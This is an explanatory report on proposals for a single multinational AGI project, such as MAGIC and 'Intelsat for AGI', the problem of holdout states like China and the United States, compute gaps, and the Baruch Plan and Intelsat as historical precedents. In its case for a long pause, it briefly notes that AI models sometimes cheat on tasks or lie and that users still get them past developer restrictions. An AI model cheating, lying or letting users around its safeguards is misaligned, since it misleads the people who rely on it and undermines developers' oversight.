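# Holdout states and continued racing against a multinational AGI project

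## What is a joint AGI project, and why does its case depend on having no rival?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do essentially all economically useful work that people do. A joint AGI project is a proposed single effort to build it, overseen by several governments, each of which would ban all other frontier AI development on its territory. The frontier is the most capable AI in existence at a given time, and the work that extends it. Advocates often call the idea a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory that many European states fund together. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage used that name for a plan to merge the leading developers' efforts into one closely guarded project.

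The main reason for wanting such a project is alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. A training process adjusts a modern AI system's weights, hundreds of billions of numbers, until the system performs well. Engineers do not write its goals line by line. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can then say with certainty how the system would act in a situation unlike its training. "Hard alignment" means that this problem needs years of work before anyone can build AGI safely. Those years may not be available, because AGI could do AI research and so lead quickly to superintelligence, AI much more capable than the best humans at all intellectual tasks. People might not get a second chance after a mistake with such a system.

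The chief alternative for those who share this worry is a halt, an agreement that no party will develop AI beyond a set limit until conditions for resuming are met. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted one. Both a joint project and a halt rely on controlling compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. Proposals usually measure a training run by its number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and forbid runs above a set number.

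Both plans can also face holdouts, states that have not joined or have left and so are not bound by the limits. A small state without chips would hardly matter, but a major power might, whether China, the United States or both.

### Two designs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest design, in which one institution would have the sole right to develop advanced AI, with a worldwide moratorium on development by anyone else. Signatory governments would order cloud-computing companies to refuse any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would check one another's enforcement. In the longer term, they would also track AI chips and withhold chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment from states that did not sign or did not comply.

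That limit now looks outdated. Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, put it at about the size of ChatGPT, but by late 2025 Scher and colleagues could point to models somewhat behind the frontier that had taken four or five times as much compute to train. MAGIC's designers had expected to lower the limit, since better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute.

MAGIC would deliberately move slowly. Its researchers would start with models no more capable than existing ones and try to make provably safe versions. If they succeeded, they would gradually expand the models' abilities. The first products would be narrow scientific tools, such as those for medical research. General-purpose systems would come later, and members would share the gains. The facility would have no internet connection and would vet its staff as a weapons laboratory does. Singapore is one suggested site, partly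 because it has good relations with both Washington and Beijing. Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly set aside the political feasibility of the moratorium, though they note that it would work better if more states took part.

The newer design is "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international body that built the first global network of communications satellites. The philosopher William MacAskill set it out in January 2026 in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The project would develop AGI and eventually superintelligence while ensuring that no single country controlled either. MacAskill counts a system as AGI only if it can do the work more cheaply than the relevant people, at any level of expertise.

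The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. The plan leaves Taiwan off the founding list to make it easier for China to join. China could join only as an ordinary member, on the presumption that the United States would not accept it as a founder.

Votes would be based on investment. The United States would hold 52% and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would be set aside for all countries in good standing, and later joiners could buy the remaining 23%, though companies that bought in would get no vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. The biggest decisions, such as what values to train into the AI, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds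 of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could block them but not pass them alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that giving other countries a real say over only a few decisions makes the plan easier for the United States to accept and less likely to become bureaucratic.

Some of the plan's provisions guard against the United States, its leading member. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and every founder's leadership could use kill switches to shut them down. If the engineering allows it, each founder would hold an encrypted part of the model's weights, so that the United States could not take the finished AGI and leave. Members would need the project's approval to train any model above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit. Non-members that kept to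 the same limit would share in the benefits, and the rest would lose AI-related trade. The arrangement is provisional, with a permanent one due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. MacAskill calls the plan a tentative best guess and expects many of its details to be wrong.

### The argument for a project over a halt

Stated as premises, the case runs like this:

1. If alignment is hard, whoever builds AGI needs years to make it safe.
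2. A sole developer can take those years, because nobody overtakes it while it waits.
3. A project also yields benefits that a halt forgoes, and gives states, companies and scientists an outlet for work that a halt would forbid.

If all three hold, a project offers the safety of a halt with something extra.

Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare for a halt of decades, which is more time than most advocates of a project would ask for. They write that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but still not be enough. As evidence, they point out that developers have not solved much easier problems. Users can still get models to produce what the developers tried to prevent, and models sometimes cheat on their tasks or lie. This does not prove that alignment takes decades, and experts disagree widely about how difficult it is. If alignment turned out to be easy,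 the first premise would be false and both plans would lose their main justification, although both camps also want time for problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.

The claim about benefits is fairly secure, though limited. Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial AI capabilities among the downsides of their own proposal. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues that a project could restrain the most dangerous abilities, above all AI research, while speeding up helpful ones such as forecasting. This might weaken the incentive to race and win industry support. As an outlet, MAGIC would give a say over AI to states that would otherwise be bystanders.

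A joint project differs less from a halt than it first appears. MIRI's draft would leave existing AI in use and allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. It also includes a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for ending the halt, so it treats the joint project as a good idea for later.

### Why the developer has to be alone

The argument for a joint project depends mostly on the premise that it is the only developer. Suppose the project has a one-year lead over its nearest rival and stops for three years to work on alignment. If nobody else is building, it loses only time. If the rival keeps building, it catches up after a year and pulls ahead over the next two, so the most capable AI in the world then belongs to a developer that never agreed to wait. The project can still finish its research, but its pause has not protected the world from dangerous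 AI for those three years.

A project that kept advancing would have a related problem. Hausenloy and colleagues expect safer designs to carry a "safety tax", meaning that a system with firm limits on what it can do will be less capable than an opaque one trained with more compute. They warn that unsafe systems win in open competition, and they propose the moratorium to prevent this. Miotti explicitly credits the global compute cap with letting MAGIC do its research without getting caught in a race.

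Intelsat for AGI depends on the same condition. Forethought expects "most of the gains" to come from a monopoly on AGI development, in law or in fact, and from a limit on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. The monopoly could come from a ban that everyone observed, or simply from nobody else being close. Forethought wants "at least a short-term monopoly" and sees value in even the ability to pause for a few months at a time. Such pauses would help a great deal if alignment needed only some extra care at the critical moment. If alignment is hard, they would be far too short, and the project would need either a very long lead or a lasting monopoly.

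Its founding membership makes that difficult. MacAskill compares the plan with a global project under the United Nations and admits that his own is less likely to include China, "which could lead to racing or conflict". Instead of relying on China's consent, he proposes getting further ahead of it. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than developers would otherwise attempt. It would reach AGI sooner as a result, but would have more room to stop and start.

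This trade is far from certain to work. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examined what would happen if Western efforts merged without China. Pooled compute might lengthen the American lead, which would give more time to pause. But China might respond by merging its own developers and speeding up, and a project sold to voters as a way to beat China might be politically harder to slow down at the critical moment. The authors were unsure whether the merger would increase or reduce racing overall, but their best guess was that it would increase it. That guess is plausible given what excluded countries would have at stake. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, and that excluded countries might steal its weights, cut corners on safety or attack it to prevent this.

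Plans that keep several developers also need every side to show restraint. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, had proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes this "Plan A" as an arms control deal between the United States and China, meant to let each take its time without worrying that the other will cut corners and race ahead. The plan falls between a single project and a halt, since it pauses software progress while the stock of chips keeps growing. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that those chips would make a broken deal more dangerous than no deal, because whoever resumed could move much faster than before.

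### If nobody knows how to build it safely

Another objection is that a monopoly would not make the project any safer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies their 2025 book on superintelligence. If people support a compute cap because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, then a project exempt from the cap is as dangerous as any other developer, just as alchemists who pool their efforts still cannot turn lead into gold. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an international collaboration would need a ban everywhere else to have enough time, but they doubt that it would use the time well.

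Their doubt is about the institution, whose head would have to refuse thousands of research proposals, probably for decades, while eager scientists promised riches and a cure for cancer. They recall that the operators at Chernobyl went ahead with their fatal test after three earlier attempts had failed, and that NASA launched *Challenger* after three delays. They say they are less confident here than on the technical question, and two disasters chosen to fit a pattern are thin evidence about how a new institution would behave. Still, the people running a project meant to build AGI will feel some pressure to build it.

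Supporters' best reply is that exempting the project from the cap need not allow it to scale. Hausenloy and colleagues would let MAGIC expand only after it had proved its existing models safe. Without that proof, it would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. Miotti likewise puts the burden of proof on the builders, who would need compelling positive evidence of safety before going further. Until then, a project that followed its rules would add no more danger than a halt, and it would have the researchers and equipment in place to look for a solution.

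This deals with the alchemists, but somebody still has to judge the evidence, and Miotti concedes that experts do not know how to demonstrate safety in this sense. The project might hope to shorten the wait by having early AGIs work on alignment. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would succeed, because the weaker systems might not solve the problem quickly, and building stronger ones creates the danger that the research is supposed to remove. So the reply depends on the project being willing to stop, possibly for many years, and a rival that keeps building can make stopping pointless.

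Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state without its consent. *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a commentary, describes this rule as a fundamental principle of international law. A major power that declined to sign could therefore train past the project's limit without violating the treaty.

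## Which powers might stay outside, and could they build AGI alone?

The absence of the United States or China would matter most, because together they have about 90% of the world's AI compute. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Adrien Abecassis, Jonathan Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share at roughly 75%, the Chinese share at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. A joint project's starting position would therefore differ greatly depending on whether it left out China, the United States or both.

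### A US-led coalition without China

Forethought's Intelsat for AGI is a detailed plan for a multinational project, but China would have strong reasons to refuse the ordinary membership on offer. It would have to give up its own frontier development in return for a minority stake. Even if China bought every share open to later joiners, it would hold only 23% of the votes, well short of the third needed to block a major decision. The founders' combined 67% would be just enough to pass one. China would also lack the kill switches that the founders would have.

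Sanctions and distrust make China more likely to refuse to join. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke note in The Wire China (2025) that the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The international network of government AI safety institutes also excluded Chinese institutions. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that in November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. Those governments might one day form the core of a US-led project, but China would find it hard to trust them because they first came together to defend against it.

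China could also stay out of the project without racing against it. MacAskill's plan offers benefits to non-members that stop frontier training, including cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, a share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate non-members' sovereignty. If China kept training, it would forgo these benefits and might lose its foreign supply of chips under the plan's trade penalty.

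The project would start ahead of a Chinese rival, with at least three-quarters of the world's compute to China's 15%. It would probably outspend China as well. Abecassis and colleagues expected American companies to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and Chinese companies to spend nearly $100 billion.

All this assumes that the United States wants partners. MacAskill thinks it would gain from sharing the cost, recruiting foreign researchers and getting priority access to advanced chips. If it preferred to go alone, he suggests, its allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or build their own AGI. He admits that many such threats seem very unlikely today, but he expects governments to behave very differently once they believe AGI is close.

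### A project of middle powers without either

The *Blueprint*, whose 29 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, describes what the allies' own project might look like. It proposes that "AI bridge powers" build frontier models together. These are countries with researchers, data and some compute, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. If they buy American or Chinese AI, the supplier could copy their data, degrade the service or cut it off, but without it they may fall behind economically and militarily.

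Both major powers are outside this project because its members want to stop depending on them. Neither would likely ask to join, since each can pay for frontier training by itself and may hope to win the race outright.

The project would start far behind both China and the United States. The *Blueprint* measures compute in "H100 equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia AI chip. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000, about a third of China's 231,000 and a fourteenth of the American total of 1,079,000.

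European plans would narrow the gap, but the frontier will move in the meantime. The European Union has committed over €20 billion to AI computing, and five planned "gigafactories" would each have more than 100,000 AI chips by 2027. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster of chips will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. At those prices, the whole European commitment would buy about one leading cluster. The projections assume that past growth rates continue, and they could easily be too low. Abecassis and colleagues note that Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs of $5–10 billion by 2026, compared with their own projection of about $1.1 billion for that year.

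Proponents of a multinational project concede that bridge powers cannot match American or Chinese investment in the short term, but hope to use resources better. They note that DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came fairly close to the frontier while spending less. They also calculate that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This figure overstates the talent readily available to the project, because it includes people who grew up elsewhere and now work for American companies, which the project would have to persuade them to leave.

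The project's supply of chips is a more serious weakness. The *Blueprint* acknowledges in its notes that the project would, in practice, need American chips to get enough computing power. The United States, one of the two holdouts, could therefore cut off that supply, although the Netherlands might retaliate by withholding the lithography machines used to make advanced chips.

The case for a joint project requires that its members be able to stop rival frontier development. A bridge-power project could not do this even if it reached the frontier, because its members could ban development only on their own territory, where there is little of it. The United States and China would carry on whether or not the project paused. Abecassis and colleagues mainly want other things from it, such as sovereignty, guaranteed access to AI and more influence over international rules. They also hope that a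 responsible project would attract scarce researchers and so push other developers to behave better. That could happen, but the immediate effect would be a third competitor.

### A Chinese-led body without the United States

The Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed in 2025, is the nearest thing to a Chinese-led coalition. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, soon joined, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). In November China's legislature ratified the agreement, and the foreign ministry put the number of founding members at 38, according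 to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

Any state may join, but the list of 37 members that SESEC published in August includes no European Union country and none of the nine proposed founders of Intelsat for AGI, one of which is the United States. An American government that wants to lead in AI itself has little reason to join. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) describes the organisation as the anchor of a Chinese approach based on open-source AI and development, and contrasts this with an American approach based on export controls. China regards those controls as an attempt to preserve technological dominance. Caixin Global (2026) also links the organisation to Beijing's ambition to lead global AI standards.

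The organisation's priorities are to train people and share technology, match suppliers of AI with countries that need it, and support the United Nations' work. At the conference where China launched it, President Xi Jinping also promised funding for 5,000 AI research projects (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The organisation does not build AI models itself, and nothing in these plans would restrict which models its members train.

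If the members decided to build AGI together, China would have to supply nearly all the compute and expertise. The members account for nearly half of the world's territory and population, by a Chinese estimate, but SESEC notes that most have limited technological capabilities. The project would start roughly where China is now, behind the United States.

### What governments have agreed so far

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which the French president Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026, is also an agreement about policy. Its signatories promise to develop common ways of evaluating frontier models and to share information about serious incidents. Developers promise to have mechanisms for shutting their models down, including during training. The text mentions loss of control as a risk but sets no limit on how capable a model may become.

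Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris declaration, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies among the signatories, while the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each. It includes Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone alongside France, Canada, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland and Bahrain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed, but their signatures do not bind the US government.

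In September 2026 Xi and President Donald Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The name is misleading, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. China calls it an AI dialogue in a statement quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). So the talks are not evidence that either government has a policy on AI that surpasses the best humans.

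At that summit, Xi called for AI to stay "under human control", while Trump intended to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reported that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

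Bessent set out the American position more fully on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, but warned that their interests "will not always coincide". ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Both governments could keep all these promises and still train new models as fast as they can.

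### How far behind is China?

The usual way to measure a lead is to count the months between the front-runner reaching some level of ability and a follower reaching it. The answer depends heavily on which abilities are tested and which models are compared.

Some accounts suggest that China does not lag at all. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that two Chinese models of 2024, Zhipu's GLM-4 and DeepSeek's V3, matched the Western frontier. In July 2026 MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East wrote that Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither article gives the test results behind its claim, so both are weak evidence of parity.

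The *Blueprint* gives more specific numbers, but they compare open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. In 2025, the best open models were about three months behind in certain capabilities. Released open models in general were more than six months behind. This lag roughly approximates the gap between China and the United States, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot make the leading open models, while American companies make the leading closed ones. The estimate could be too high or too low, since a company in either country may have a better model that it has not released. Still, it suggests that a lag of some months is more plausible than parity or a gap of several years.

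China is much further behind in compute. In October 2025, the United States had 4.7 times as many H100 equivalents as China, according to a database of chip clusters kept by the research group Epoch AI. The database would miss any cluster that outsiders didn't know about. The count is also more than a year old, and both countries have been building quickly since, so the exact ratio has probably changed. But China would have needed to build far faster than the United States to close a gap of that size.

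Compute affects how soon a country could reach AGI more than whether it could get there. A developer needs chips for many experiments, failed attempts and serving customers, as well as for the final training run. A country with a fifth of America's compute could still concentrate enough in one place for a few very large runs. China has the money to do this, so a shortage of advanced chips is the more likely obstacle. Its companies were expected to invest nearly $100 billion in 2025, almost five times what the *Blueprint* projects for the leading cluster in 2028.

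What China could do without foreign suppliers therefore depends on its domestic chip output. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the world's fastest supercomputer, LineShine, was built using only Chinese chips. This shows that China can equip at least one enormous machine by itself, but not how many AI chips its factories make in a year or how many of those chips work well. Supercomputer speed rankings also usually test high-precision scientific calculations, whereas AI training mostly uses simpler arithmetic on a larger scale. LineShine makes it harder to argue that a complete chip embargo would stop China, but it is a poor guide to how quickly China could expand its computing power.

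No third country comes close. Germany's Jupiter, one of Europe's largest public supercomputers, has 24,000 graphics processors, the type of chip used for AI. France has the AI company Mistral and is building a large public machine of its own. Abecassis and colleagues doubt that any bridge power could sustain a frontier programme with domestic compute unless it put its economy on something like a war footing, and think very few could do so even then. A middle power that refused to join a multinational project might deprive it of researchers or chipmaking equipment but would be unlikely to overtake it.

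The United States is the state best able to build AGI alone, if any state can. China could plausibly do it too, probably somewhat later. Nobody knows how much compute AGI will take, and a method that needed less would help whichever country was short of chips.

### Is the Chinese government trying to build AGI?

A country that could build AGI may not want to. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue in The Wire China that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". By contrast, many American politicians and technology executives describe a race between the United States and China, and some prominent think tanks have called for a government AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

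Their case rests mainly on Chinese leaders' priorities. The leadership had not made AGI a national target, and most influential policy advisers doubted that current methods would reach it soon. The government's AI+ Initiative promotes AI use throughout the economy, as part of a move away from growth based on cheap exports. The authors saw no sign of a large state investment in a single AGI project. They also cite steps towards an AI law, and note that China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes proposed international work on preventing serious risks. In their view, the real race is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation at home.

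The evidence that China is racing to AGI is less direct. China is investing heavily in compute, it has built a leading supercomputer without foreign chips, and its companies release models close to the frontier. These are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders intend, because a government would want all of them whether it was racing to AGI or just wanted to use AI widely in factories and hospitals without depending on American suppliers.

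Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke make the stronger case for the period they describe, because a national target would have been hard to pursue without telling the ministries and companies that had to meet it. But they wrote in 2025, and advisers who then thought AGI was far off may have changed their minds as models improved. In a July 2026 speech, Xi asked how people are to "get along with thinking machines" and keep decisions secure when algorithms take part in them. The speech suggests he takes advanced AI seriously, but it does not commit China to building AGI.

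China could also become a dangerous holdout even if its government never made AGI a goal. DeepSeek was raising $1.5 billion in July 2026 at a valuation of $71 billion, and Moonshot was already releasing models with trillions of parameters. If companies like these kept improving their models for commercial reasons, they could approach AGI unless the government stopped them. The same is true of the United States, where private companies do most of the frontier work and the president has resisted new limits on it.

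## What happened when the Soviet Union refused earlier joint projects?

The United States has twice offered to put a powerful new technology under an international body, and both times the Soviet Union refused and built its own. The first offer, in 1946, covered atomic energy. The Soviet refusal ended that plan, because the United States would not give up its own bombs while the Soviet Union might be making some. The second offer, in the 1960s, covered communications satellites. The new organisation, Intelsat, built a global network without Soviet help, and the rival Soviet network did Intelsat's members no harm.

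### One authority for all dangerous atomic work

American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and many scientists and officials soon called for "international control" of the technology to prevent an arms race. That December, Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on the subject. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history written partly for its lessons about AI, describes how the State Department then worked out what to propose to the commission.

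The result was the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946. It is named after Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who chaired the committee, but most of it came from a group of experts under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They assumed that inspecting national atomic programmes would not be enough. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines, refineries and production plants, and do all atomic work that had military uses. States could still run power stations on fuel supplied by the authority.

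This plan closely resembled a joint AGI project. Oppenheimer's group wanted the authority to spread its reactors across several countries, so that no state would be left with all of them if the authority collapsed. Intelsat for AGI proposes dividing an AGI project's data centres among countries for much the same reason.

The report had two weak points. It proposed "denaturing" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope, which was meant to make the fuel hard to use in a bomb. Soon after the report came out, other scientists correctly called this impractical. The report also deliberately left out enforcement. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, the aim was to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

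President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier acceptable to Congress and conservatives, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and made his own changes. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Under his version, any state that broke the rules would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape. He also left most mining and refining to private companies.

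### Who would go first

The Baruch Plan would have taken effect in stages, starting with a survey of each country's atomic resources. This mainly meant Soviet resources, because the United States would not have had to reveal anything comparable at that point. An international authority would then have gradually taken control of the most dangerous plants, and would only have licensed or inspected the rest. The United States would have given up its bombs only at the end, and could have kept making them for most of the process.

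Zaidi and Dafoe call this arrangement a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could see the Soviet survey and then withdraw, having given up almost nothing. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made the same complaint at the time. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. An inspection could also reveal the locations of Soviet atomic plants to American bombers.

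Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days after Baruch's speech with a plan that reversed Baruch's order and put disarmament first. States would promise never to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would still apply. The United States could not accept this because, as the only country with bombs, it would have disarmed before it had any reliable way to check what the Soviet Union was doing.

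Much of the public argument was about the veto, which probably mattered less. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann doubted its importance because, if a major power broke the treaty, the other signatories would be free to respond, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council did. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and suggest that Baruch had told the American public so often that the veto issue was essential that he could no longer compromise on it.

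Soviet diplomats did make a small concession. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, follows the talks through the autumn using documents from Stalin's files. In October, a scientific adviser to the delegation warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November, the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked to add permanent inspection bodies to the Soviet proposal, and Stalin approved. The concession was limited because these bodies would belong to the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

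In December 1946 the commission voted ten to none for a report that contained Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report passed, but the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. The talks continued without success, and the United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which followed in 1957, was much weaker and relied on partial measures to limit the spread of weapons.

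### Building bombs during the talks

Neither side stopped its weapons programme while its diplomats negotiated. The United States had about seven atomic bombs in January 1946, 13 at the end of 1947, 50 in 1948 and more than 100 in 1949. It tested two at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in July 1946, weeks after Baruch's speech. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, long before he saw any American plan. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

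The Soviet test surprised most American planners. In 1944 two of the government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned that other countries could catch up within four years. They were almost exactly right, counting from the first American test in July 1945. Later officials expected the American monopoly to last longer. One war plan assumed that it would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile, and thought the Soviet Union could not quickly use its low-grade uranium.

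Groves helped shorten the American lead. He supported the publication of an official account of how the United States had built the bomb, believing it would be of little use to the Soviet Union. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. Spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs supplied much more sensitive information.

### Could any terms have succeeded?

Historians disagree about how much the American terms contributed to the failure. Critics of the United States say that it never made a fair offer, and the historian Shane Maddock argues that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda. A milder criticism is that the offer was sincere when Oppenheimer's group wrote it but became one-sided when Baruch revised it. *The Baruch Plan*, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in 1972, however, calls it "an early, serious attempt" at control. But according to Zaidi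 and Dafoe, the administration had lost whatever hope it had of a deal by the middle of 1946 and kept negotiating mainly so that the Soviet Union would get the blame. American generals wanted the bomb to offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe.

Other historians put more weight on Stalin, who they think would have refused almost any terms. He had committed himself to a Soviet bomb, did not seem to fear an arms race and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either. The Wilson Center documents fit this view. Stalin and Molotov paid close attention to how their proposals looked, but this does not mean they wanted an agreement.

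Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had several causes, any of which might have been enough. They consider inspection the most basic problem. American leaders would have needed a great deal of access to be sure the Soviet Union had no secret programme, and Soviet leaders would have seen that much access as a threat to their survival. Clearer drafting or a better negotiator could not have removed this conflict. They suggest success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945, equal military strength on both sides or much less rivalry over Europe and Asia.

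This is the most convincing account, though the evidence about Stalin is weaker than it seems. Gromyko was remembering events from decades earlier, and historians know far more about American decisions than Soviet ones. The United States also never offered to stop making bombs while the two sides worked out a treaty, so nobody knows how Stalin would have responded. But he had started his bomb programme before there was any plan to reject, so a fairer offer might only have made his refusal more embarrassing.

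### Intelsat and the Soviet alternative

American leaders wanted a global satellite system for prestige. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into space, but the United States was ahead in communications satellites. In January 1961 President Kennedy invited all nations, including the Soviet Union, to help develop a system. The invitation did not mean his government was counting on Soviet participation. *Coordination of a Separate Communications Satellite System Under the INTELSAT Agreements* (Hadar, 1991) lists discouraging a competing Soviet or European system among the political benefits the United States expected from foreign partners.

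The negotiations were not very welcoming to the Soviet Union either. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that American officials avoided the United Nations partly because they feared Soviet delays. They also wanted votes in proportion to use of the system, while developing countries were likely to want one vote each. The United States, the Western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement in August 1964. It gave the United States about 60% of the votes and guaranteed it at least half.

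According to the CIA memorandum *Intersputnik* (1972), the Soviet Union had three main objections. It would have received only 0.5% of the votes. The agreement aimed at a "single" global system, which Soviet officials saw as hostile to their own satellites. And only members of the International Telecommunication Union could join, which kept out East Germany, North Vietnam, North Korea and China.

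A simpler reason is that the Soviet Union did not need Intelsat. Most of its long-distance communications were inside its own borders, and it could launch its own satellites. The State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*, written before the agreement, presumed that the Soviet Union already had the technology. The Soviet Union launched its first communications satellite, Molniya-1, in April 1965, the same month as Intelsat's first.

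It is hard to say how much the voting rules mattered, since a country's votes depended on its use of the system and the Soviet Union would have used it very little. The Soviet Union did join Inmarsat, an international satellite service for ships. By the mid-1980s it had a 14% stake, second only to the American 23%, according to Downing's *Cooperation and Competition in Satellite Communication*. Soviet leaders were therefore willing to join a satellite organisation in which the United States was the largest member, at least when they had a substantial share and ships that needed the service.

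The Soviet Union presented a draft for Intersputnik, its rival to Intelsat, to its allies in April 1967 and to the United Nations in August 1968. The draft gave every country one vote, in deliberate contrast to Intelsat, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 embarrassed its sponsors. Nine communist countries signed the final agreement in Moscow on 15 November 1971. Since only the Soviet Union could build and launch the satellites, the CIA expected it to make the important decisions whatever the voting rules.

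### What the split cost Intelsat

By May 1972 Intelsat had 83 members, seven working satellites and more than 50 ground stations. Intersputnik had nine members and was still testing a prototype satellite. The CIA gave Intersputnik little chance of becoming a serious competitor and expected it to be used mainly to exchange television programmes and improve military communications within the Warsaw Pact.

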